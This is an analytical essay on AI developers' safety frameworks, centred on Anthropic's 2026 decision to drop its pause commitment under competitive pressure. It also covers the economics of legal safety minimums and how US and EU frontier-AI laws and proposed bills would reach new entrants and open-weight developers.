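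In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception considerably. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

Anthropic therefore had a broad competitor clause six months before OpenAI. If OpenAI learned from Anthropic's framework, it may have learned from this clause too. But both companies could have got the idea from METR, which had recommended such flexibility to all developers in 2023. Karnofsky (2026) quotes METR's proposal in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The proposal would let a developer keep going if its rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous and it had exhausted other ways to stop them, but the developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that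 its own work was no longer safe.

Anthropic gave other reasons for loosening some of its promises. In May 2025, the month it switched on its stronger ASL-3 safeguards, the company decided that ASL-3 security didn't have to stop sophisticated employees from stealing a model. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the dangers in question didn't call for that protection. Karnofsky thinks stopping such employees would also have been unrealistic in the time available. Competition may have mattered indirectly, since a company with no rivals could have taken longer.

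On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that the more careful companies would then no longer be in a position to study how to make AI safe. According to Futurism, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that he saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

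Anthropic's reasoning here is almost exactly the argument that the least careful serious competitor sets the standard, even though the company is best known for arguing the opposite. But Anthropic also wrote that the situation it described "has not yet arisen". It changed its policy because it expected a careless rival to put it in that position later.

### What replaced the pause

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. On its own, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological weapons. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and why it thinks the benefits justify those dangers.

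Several harder promises moved to the list for the industry, including security strong enough to stop state hackers from stealing a model's weights. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy required Anthropic to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. In version 3.0, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument of this kind, at a higher threshold, but doesn't commit to making one alone. Williams and Freund also stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

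Anthropic must meet extra requirements if it concludes that AI systems like its own are creating a high risk across the industry but proceeds partly because its own contribution is small. It must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', explain the benefits of proceeding, and say what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of the directors, must both approve the report.

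Appendix A of the policy contains three commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic will delay a "highly capable" model if it is clearly ahead and can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It will also delay such a model if every competitor that has or will soon have one can make that argument and Anthropic's protection is weaker than theirs. Finally, if a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

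Williams and Freund welcome the promise to match better safeguards because it puts a small race to the top in writing. But it covers only improvements that Anthropic can make about as easily as its rival, so it does not protect the burdensome safety work that competition threatens most.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When rivals' conduct gives it more freedom | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Similar organisations don't adopt similar protections | A rival is close, and Anthropic lacks strong evidence that all close rivals are careful |
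| Who decides | Chief executive or someone he designates; the board can reverse the decision | No special procedure | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and the trust if the comparison with rivals is important |
| What it must publish | An acknowledgement of the change | Nothing specific to the clause | A Risk Report, including a comparison with rivals if it relies on one |
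| What protection remains | More than the rival has, with no meaningful rise in overall risk | No stated minimum | At least ASL-3 against chemical and biological weapons |

The companies treat uncertainty in opposite ways. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards until it can show that a rival is careless, whereas Anthropic has no duty to delay unless it can show that it is clearly ahead or that its close rivals are careful. Anthropic admits in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its judgement.

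### Ahead of everyone, or level with a careless rival

Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model and a ten-month lead, and its safety work will take another twelve months. Suppose also that it considers a lead of three months or less insignificant (the policy gives no figure). If its rivals don't wait, Anthropic must delay for seven months, until its lead shrinks to three. Its duty to delay then ends, with five months of safety work unfinished. Anthropic has promised to use most of its lead for safety work, but it hasn't promised to delay so long that it falls behind.

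Suppose a careless rival will finish an equally capable model in the same month as Anthropic. Anthropic isn't clearly ahead, so its commitment as leader doesn't apply. The second commitment applies only if all the close competitors are careful, so the one careless rival cancels it even if OpenAI and Google are careful. That rival presumably has no better safeguards for Anthropic to copy. Anthropic could therefore release its model without showing that it had contained the risk. It would still have to keep its ASL-3 protections, publish its reasoning and, if it relied heavily on the comparison with its rival, get approval from the board and the trust.

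The old policy might have led to the same result in the second case, because Anthropic could have used its exception. The old and new policies differ more when Anthropic doesn't know how careful its rivals are.

| Anthropic's position | Policy from October 2024 | Policy from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly ahead | Pause until the required safeguards are ready | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, or has lost its significant lead |
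| Level with a rival known to be careless | May lower its safeguards, and must press the government to act | No duty to delay |
| Level with rivals whose safeguards it can't judge | Pause until the required safeguards are ready | No duty to delay |
| Level with rivals known to be careful | Pause until the required safeguards are ready | Delay until it is at least as well protected as they are |

The third row is probably the most realistic, given how little OpenAI says it knows about other labs' standards. In that case, a careful competitor that keeps its safety work secret leaves Anthropic as free to proceed as a careless one does. Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, sees the appendix mainly as a signal of Anthropic's intentions and doesn't expect it to solve the coordination problem.

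### The revisions up to July 2026

Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times by July and didn't give rivals' conduct as the reason for any of the changes. All four revisions appear in the change log in version 3.4 (2026).

In April, version 3.1 added that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in situations that Appendix A doesn't cover. Anthropic called this a clarification, and the sentence creates no duty. Still, the company later did what the sentence describes when it delayed its next training run by six weeks, a decision that InfoCom reports it made independently of any security incident. Version 3.2, later in April, gave the trust more power over outside reviews.

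Some changes made the thresholds harder to reach. In version 3.0, the threshold for new kinds of chemical or biological weapons covered a model that could significantly help a team with expert support. Since version 3.3 in May, the model has to be able to replace the scarce specialists such a team would otherwise need to recruit. A model that is very useful to the team but can't replace those specialists no longer meets the threshold.

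The definition of "highly capable" matters most for competition, because the two commitments to delay apply only to models that meet it. In February, a model met it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By July, either of two conditions was enough. The first was that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second was that AI progress had doubled in speed, plausibly because AI was automating research, with further acceleration likely to follow.

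In version 3.4, Anthropic explained that steady or slowing progress would not meet the second test, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. It wants the threshold to mark the start of self-reinforcing acceleration, and admits that this has been difficult to define. METR's later estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled in a year does not establish that the threshold was met, because it covered only well-specified tasks. Anthropic's test concerns AI capabilities as a whole, and compares current progress with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much to research. Until Anthropic decides that a model has crossed the threshold, neither commitment to delay applies, however far ahead Anthropic is.

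Version 3.4 also requires Anthropic to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. Previously, all staff with ordinary clearance received them. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information. Fewer employees can now check what the public isn't told, but Anthropic promised to disclose each redaction in the public version.

### The case for dropping the promise

Karnofsky argued for the change for about a year before Anthropic made it. He would gain financially if the company avoided a long pause, but his argument is detailed enough to judge on its merits. He thinks the old policy would have required Anthropic to protect its models against state-backed attackers, perhaps within two years. He saw no plausible way to do that so soon without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that it would have a similar effect.

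A pause that long would have helped only if others had joined it or governments had responded to it, and Karnofsky doubts either would have happened. He thinks a lone pause would have looked like a false alarm, because Anthropic would have struggled to prove its models were dangerous. He says one might be the best option if the evidence and the politics were different.

The promise was also affecting Anthropic's judgement. Its staff were under enormous pressure to conclude that a model hadn't crossed one of the higher thresholds, because the company might have to stop work if it decided otherwise. Karnofsky felt this pressure himself, though he doesn't think they made any unreasonable decisions. Anthropic considered defining its future safeguards so that they would be easy to comply with, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

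Williams and Freund compare three choices. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it until it hurt the company and then used the exception, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last, because the exception would have tempted Anthropic to claim that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. Their first reaction to the new policy was rather negative, but they came to see it more favourably, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause.

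### The case for keeping it

Even so, Williams and Freund think dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, a release without adequate safeguards would have obviously broken a promise, and a pause would have shown governments that the company was serious. If Anthropic now calls the danger unacceptable in a Risk Report and then justifies the release, it won't get the same reaction.

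A promise to pause is easy to keep until a pause is needed, so its value depends on whether the company will stop when stopping is expensive. Anthropic withdrew its promise before it faced that choice, and so kept the reputation it had earned in the meantime without having to pause. Customers, staff and regulators may give its next promise less weight. Williams and Freund report that some people had lost trust in the company because it let them think the commitment was binding. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

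thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust, and notes that Karnofsky wasn't at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. On LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, the discussion of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* includes a harsher response from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity. He wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy, and asked readers to remember that he had been right to call it empty. A commenter then asked where he had said so in advance.

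Anthropic's argument also assumes that a responsible developer remains responsible while keeping up with careless ones. If it releases equally dangerous models just as quickly, outsiders gain little from its good intentions. Anthropic's defenders can answer that it would still have its biological filters and publish the risks. Those advantages are real, but much smaller than the benefit of holding back a dangerous model.

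The new policy probably gives Anthropic's staff a weaker reason to finish safety work on time. Karnofsky says the old policy helped make the company's models much harder to trick into helping with weapons, and he thinks this worked mostly because everyone knew the goal was public and had the leadership's support. He concedes that embarrassment and bad performance reviews are a weaker threat than having to stop training, but hopes more realistic goals will make up for this.

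His best argument is against promising to stop for years, and promising a shorter stop would have avoided much of the problem. Anthropic could have committed to waiting up to two months for unfinished safeguards, whatever its rivals did. It later chose to wait six weeks, so it could evidently tolerate a delay of that length. Williams and Freund also suggest less demanding commitments, such as minimum spending on the safety roadmap or board approval before the release of any model above a certain capability. They also think a company that believes only regulation can solve the problem should campaign harder for it.

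Other developers could use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without publishing anything like its Risk Reports. Karnofsky hopes they will adopt policies like Anthropic's, and doubts that the old kind of policy would have made any frontier company slow down significantly. OpenAI did pause some training later in 2026 after serious incidents, so the pause doesn't show that its framework alone would have made it stop.

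### Which rivals Anthropic had in mind

Anthropic didn't name the developers with the weakest protections. Karnofsky also refused to, but said that some companies "not terribly far behind the frontier" would see a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. City AM named OpenAI in its headline and listed Google, xAI and Chinese developers as competitors. Those names were the newspaper's interpretation, and the companies differ widely in how much safety work they do.

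If Anthropic mainly feared OpenAI and Google DeepMind, it loosened its promise because of two companies that have frameworks much like its own and are not low-safety entrants. Their leaders may have had the same worry about Anthropic. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Three fairly careful companies can keep one another from slowing down, even with no reckless company among them, if none trusts the others to wait.

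Karnofsky's account gives more support to the view that less careful companies set the standard. He disagrees with Amodei's comparison of AI development to a prisoner's dilemma, because he thinks some rivals don't want a general slowdown and would use a pause to catch up. A promise from Anthropic to pause if these rivals also paused would have no effect on them.

Which rivals matter depends on how long the pause would last. A six-week pause would help only companies that are already very close, such as OpenAI and Google. A pause of several years, which Karnofsky feared the old policy would require, would let xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot catch up as well, even if OpenAI and Google also paused.

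The claim that the least careful entrant sets the standard therefore needs amending. A delay of weeks depends on whether a few similar companies trust one another to wait. A low-safety entrant a year behind becomes important when safety work requires a delay of a year or more, and Anthropic stopped promising delays that long.

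## What a legal minimum would change

Suppose four developers each have a 2% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, and a fifth, careless one has a 10% chance. If these risks are independent, there is a 17% chance each year that at least one of the five causes a catastrophe. If the four careful developers cut their own risk to 0.5%, that chance falls to about 12%. If they change nothing and the fifth cuts its risk to 2%, it falls to just under 10%. The numbers are invented, but they show why better behaviour by most of the industry may not be enough.

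Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, argued in 2025 that a race to the top has to be paired with "lifting up the floor". He accepts that competition can make companies safer. When users complained that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were untrustworthy, for example, each company had a reason to find a fix before the other did. But he thinks pressure to be safer doesn't ensure that nobody acts unsafely. He calls getting every relevant developer to adopt good enough practices the "adoption problem", and points to Meta's long delay in publishing a safety framework.

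Adler adds that, as far as he knows, Anthropic never claimed a race to the top would be sufficient. Amodei said in November 2026 that it would not be. Mathur reports Amodei's view that voluntary commitments are not enough, because one company's failure could put the public at risk even if most developers followed safety standards.

### The theory of minimum standards

In Shaked and Sutton's model, the less safe company stays that way to avoid a price war with the safer one. A legal minimum can take away that option. In Uri Ronnen's *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (1991), a minimum standard forces the low-quality company to improve, which makes the two products more alike and increases price competition. The high-quality company then improves its own product to set it apart from its rival's.

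The table applies this to a simple case in which the up-front cost of developing a product rises with the square of its quality, and supplying another customer costs nothing. Quality is on an arbitrary scale, and each company's profit without a standard is set to 100.

| Minimum standard | Rival's quality | Leader's quality | Rival's profit | Leader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 25.3 | 100 | 100 |
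| 6 | 6 | 25.5 | 94 | 92 |
| 8 | 8 | 26.0 | 56 | 78 |
| Just above 9.6 | Leaves the market | 25.0 | 0 | 128 |

A standard of 8 raises the rival's quality by two-thirds but the leader's by only about 2.5%, because further improvement is expensive for a company that is already good. Buyers get better products at lower prices, and both companies earn less. Once the standard is about twice the quality the rival would have chosen, it becomes a barrier to entry, and the rival leaves because it can't make money. The leader then lowers its quality below its original level and charges 16% more than it did without a standard.

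Several of Ronnen's assumptions fail for AI. Buyers in his model see quality before they pay and value all of it, whereas buyers of AI mostly can't see the safety work that protects outsiders and wouldn't pay for it if they could. A leader therefore has no commercial reason to do more of that work when a rival catches up. Some safety work, such as OpenAI's monitoring, also costs money every time a customer uses the model, and a law requiring such monitoring could raise prices. Ronnen's model also assumes that every company obeys the standard, but a foreign developer that publishes its weights might not.

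A legal minimum can still help, in a different way, with safety work that customers won't pay for. In the earlier pricing example, the leader could afford to spend only 8 more per unit on safety than the entrant. If a law made the entrant spend 2 per unit on the same kind of work, and nothing else changed, the leader could afford the full 10. The law wouldn't make the leader spend more, but a leader that already wanted to do the work could keep doing it.

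### Whom the existing laws reach

The main laws identify powerful models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations in California and New York, and 10²⁵ in the EU.

| Law | Thresholds | A new low-safety entrant | A foreign open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ operations; full duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Light duties until its revenue is high enough | Covered on the same terms, but hard to punish |
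| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same two figures | Escapes the main duties until its revenue is high enough | Covered on the same terms if people use its model in New York |
| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from 2028 | Apparently the same | Probably as in California | Probably as in California |
| EU rules for general-purpose models, since August 2025 | 10²⁵ operations for the safety duties; no revenue threshold | Covered once it offers the model in the EU | Covered, even if the model is free |

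The American laws mainly require disclosure. A large developer in California must publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents, but it decides what the framework promises. Since the state can fine it for breaking those promises, it has a reason to promise less. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own safety policy. Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent compliance audits, according to Tam's *United States*, but a company can still pass such an audit by keeping weak promises.

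The EU rules are closer to a real minimum. The developer of a model above the threshold must test it, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order a model off the market. It can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold if the model is capable enough.

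That last power matters because some strong open-weight models take surprisingly little computing to train. Training computation is commonly estimated by multiplying the number of parameters active for each piece of text by the number of pieces, then by six. DeepSeek's V3 had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion pieces, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of California's. The same calculation for Z.ai's GLM-5 gives about 7 × 10²⁴. Later training adds to these totals, and GLM-5.3, the successor that nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits, may have used more. But a developer could evidently get fairly close to the frontier without crossing California's threshold.

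The gap is likely to grow. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take less than 10²⁵ a little over two years from now.

If its model crosses the law's threshold, a foreign developer with no American staff or assets still has little to fear from a state fine. An American cloud company that offers the model would be easier to fine, but SB 53 puts its duties on whoever trained the model, not on companies that only host it.

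#### A start-up with $450 million in revenue

Suppose an American start-up earns $450 million in 2026 and releases a model in January 2027 that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. It has done almost no safety work. In California, it has to publish some basic information about the model and report critical incidents. It doesn't have to write a safety framework, and the law's fines apply only to large developers.

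Suppose the model succeeds and the start-up earns $5 billion in 2027. California's $500 million test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so the full duties begin only in January 2028. The start-up could compete with Anthropic and OpenAI without those duties for all of 2027, which is longer than either company's usual lead over its American rivals. In the EU, the safety duties would apply from its first European sale. If it had trained the model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations instead, California's law wouldn't apply at any revenue, but the European duties still would.

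Lawmakers have a sensible reason for exempting small companies. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* notes that SB 53 was meant to keep the burden off smaller providers, most of which will never build a dangerous model. But a company's revenue last year is a poor measure of what its new model can do. Spending is a better measure, since a company usually has to buy chips before it has customers.

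Anthropic's proposal from June 2026 uses both computing and financial thresholds. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the proposal would cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The start-up would be covered in January 2027 if it spent $1.2 billion on research, but not if it spent $900 million. Anthropic also wants the government to review the thresholds at least once a year and eventually base them on what models can do.

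### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed in 2026

In June, Amodei explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* why he wanted the law to require more than disclosure. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, nobody knew what form the risks would take, and a detailed law might have required pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. After Mythos, he thought the risks were clear enough to treat AI models more like aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they can fly.

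Under this plan, a qualified third party would test each model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could bring on the other risks sooner. The government could block a model if the tests showed an unacceptable risk, with protections against political favouritism. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

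In June, the power to block applied to deployment. Amodei's November essay proposed that regulators also be able to stop a company from training a model or using it internally, and that companies assess the risks before doing either. He also proposed embedded evaluators, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build its successors, and a ban on crossing certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. An agency could extend the waiting period, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

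A legal minimum would affect competition most if it made companies wait before using new models for research. By the same calculation as for Anthropic's 14-day trial, a 90-day wait sets a company back 15 days if the new model would make research 20% faster, and 45 days if it would double the speed. A rival that doesn't wait would therefore close a three-month gap in two to six generations of models. If every company waits, none gains on the others. But Amodei's wait is for models with significantly greater capabilities, and lawmakers would have to decide whether that includes a model that only catches up with the leader. If it doesn't, followers could keep using their newest models for research while the leader waits.

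OpenAI's proposals went in the same direction but were less detailed. In September it asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that models must pass before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election* (Jolyen) reports that on 4 November OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, called for enforceable standards and ways to restrict or shut down dangerous systems. It also reports the doubts of Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies. In 2024 OpenAI had opposed California's earlier safety bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down.

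Later that month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that all developers would promise not to cross until they could better monitor and understand their models. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he didn't suggest a number or a starting date. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, repeats the idea and adds that common standards should keep cautious developers from being "at a competitive disadvantage". It doesn't propose a law or name anyone to enforce the limits.

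A developer could get under a computing threshold by training more efficiently, but couldn't avoid a limit on perplexity that way. Anyone could also measure the perplexity of an open-weight model. But developers would need to agree on a common test text that none of their models had seen in training. A promise among willing companies also wouldn't restrain an unwilling one, a problem that Amodei's proposal handles much better.

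Neither company's plan is close to becoming law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's ideas met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams. The main bill in the House is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so a model trained like DeepSeek's V3 would fall far below it.

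### The charge that leaders want to keep rivals out

Economists have long suspected that companies ask for regulation because it protects them. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain rules designed mainly for their own benefit. Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. A leading company may welcome a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals more.

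Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, criticized Amodei's November essay, arguing that regulation for laboratories with armies of lawyers lets established companies write the rules and "close the club" behind them. Tom's Hardware quotes Max von Thun, who warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel".

The motive is easy to see because open-weight models are only about four months behind. Tom's Hardware cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic had both been warning policymakers about powerful Chinese open models. Anthropic also supports export controls on chips. In the reply that thezvi reproduces, Amodei says the controls would give democracies more leverage in negotiating AI safety agreements, and that supporting them has caused problems with partners Anthropic depends on. Even if both claims are true, the controls would make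 it harder for Anthropic's Chinese rivals to compete, however safe their models are.

Yet the proposed testing rules don't seem well designed to keep out cheap competitors. By the estimates above, DeepSeek's V3 and GLM-5 would both fall below the computing threshold in Anthropic's June framework. A start-up without much revenue or research spending would also be exempt. Most of the burden would fall on Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and a few others. This is evidence against the view that the framework was written to stop Chinese open models, but exempting those models would be a serious gap if they became dangerous.

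#### The draft bill

The leaked October draft bill is better evidence of self-protection than of a plan to exclude entrants. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek a block, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

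These provisions would have made it harder to stop any developer's model, including a reckless entrant's. In the reactions thezvi collected in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Nathan Calvin complained that courts might find it harder to block a dangerous model than under existing law. thezvi himself concluded that Anthropic was more afraid of the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than concerned about the government's ability to enforce them against everyone.

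Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was less critical, calling the bill pretty reasonable, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways. He thought it might make sense to limit the government's powers if a president could use them against a company he disliked. Anthropic had good reason to worry about that, given its dispute with the Pentagon and the nearly three weeks in June when, CNA reports, Washington forced it to suspend its most advanced models. That worry explains the high bar for blocking a model, but not why the states should lose powers too.

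Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes him promising to clarify the states' role, including in regulating whether a developer can shut its models down. In the November essay, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling" and that obeying it shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. Trahan had announced a similar change to the FRONTIER Act eleven days earlier, so that stronger state laws would stay in force.

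A leader's support for regulation doesn't reveal much about its motives. A leader that wants to do safety work gains from any law that makes the entrant do some too, but it would also gain from a law that shut the entrant out. Von Thun accepts that many of the safety concerns are genuine, but the companies could also have commercial reasons. Asking what a particular rule would do is more useful than asking why a leader supports it.

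### Telling a floor from a barrier

A safety floor lets a new company compete once it has done the required safety work. Testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons qualifies as a floor if a start-up can take the same tests as Google and pass by the same criteria. A ban on models from a particular country doesn't qualify, because no amount of safety work would get a model past it. Security concerns might justify such a ban, but that would need a separate argument.

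A testing requirement that applies equally to all developers can still be a barrier for small ones if its costs are fixed. If testing and paperwork cost every developer $50 million a year, that would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue but 11% of the revenue of the start-up with $450 million. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argues that inconsistent state rules are especially expensive for smaller businesses, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). A single national minimum would reduce that expense, and public funding for a small developer's first evaluation would also lower its costs. An exemption based on revenue would save the start-up money too, but it could leave a dangerous model untested.

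The choice of evaluators matters for the same reason. Bullock noted that the draft bill didn't require the government to license evaluators, and he expected unlicensed ones to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Anthropic's June framework had proposed rating evaluators and assigning them to companies. If established developers instead helped decide who could evaluate their rivals, they could use the audits to delay those rivals. A deadline for each decision and a right of appeal would make that harder.

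Open-weight models are the most difficult case. A rule requiring every developer to monitor how customers use its model would outlaw open weights, because a developer can't monitor people who run the model on their own computers. A rule based on test results could still allow some open-weight models. Evaluators could remove a model's refusals, as its users can, and measure how much it then helps with weapons or cyberattacks. Developers could release a model in any form if it gave little help, but they could not publish the weights of one that gave a lot. The same limit would apply to Anthropic and OpenAI if they wanted to publish their models' weights.

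It also matters whether a legal minimum would require the leaders to change anything. thezvi writes that the major laboratories already test their models before release and use outside testers. A law that required only this would change almost nothing for them but could still burden a newcomer. A 90-day wait or an enforceable limit on training would constrain the leaders most, which makes it less likely that they are asking for these rules just to keep others out.

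After a few years, the market would provide some evidence of whether the standard was set well. If it works as in the middle rows of the table, new companies keep entering, their models become safer and prices don't rise much. If entrants disappear while the leaders raise prices and do no more safety work than before, the standard is probably too high or covers the wrong things. Lawmakers would need to collect figures on entry, prices and safety from the start, and examine companies exempted by the thresholds separately, because a dangerous entrant could otherwise look like healthy competition in the data.
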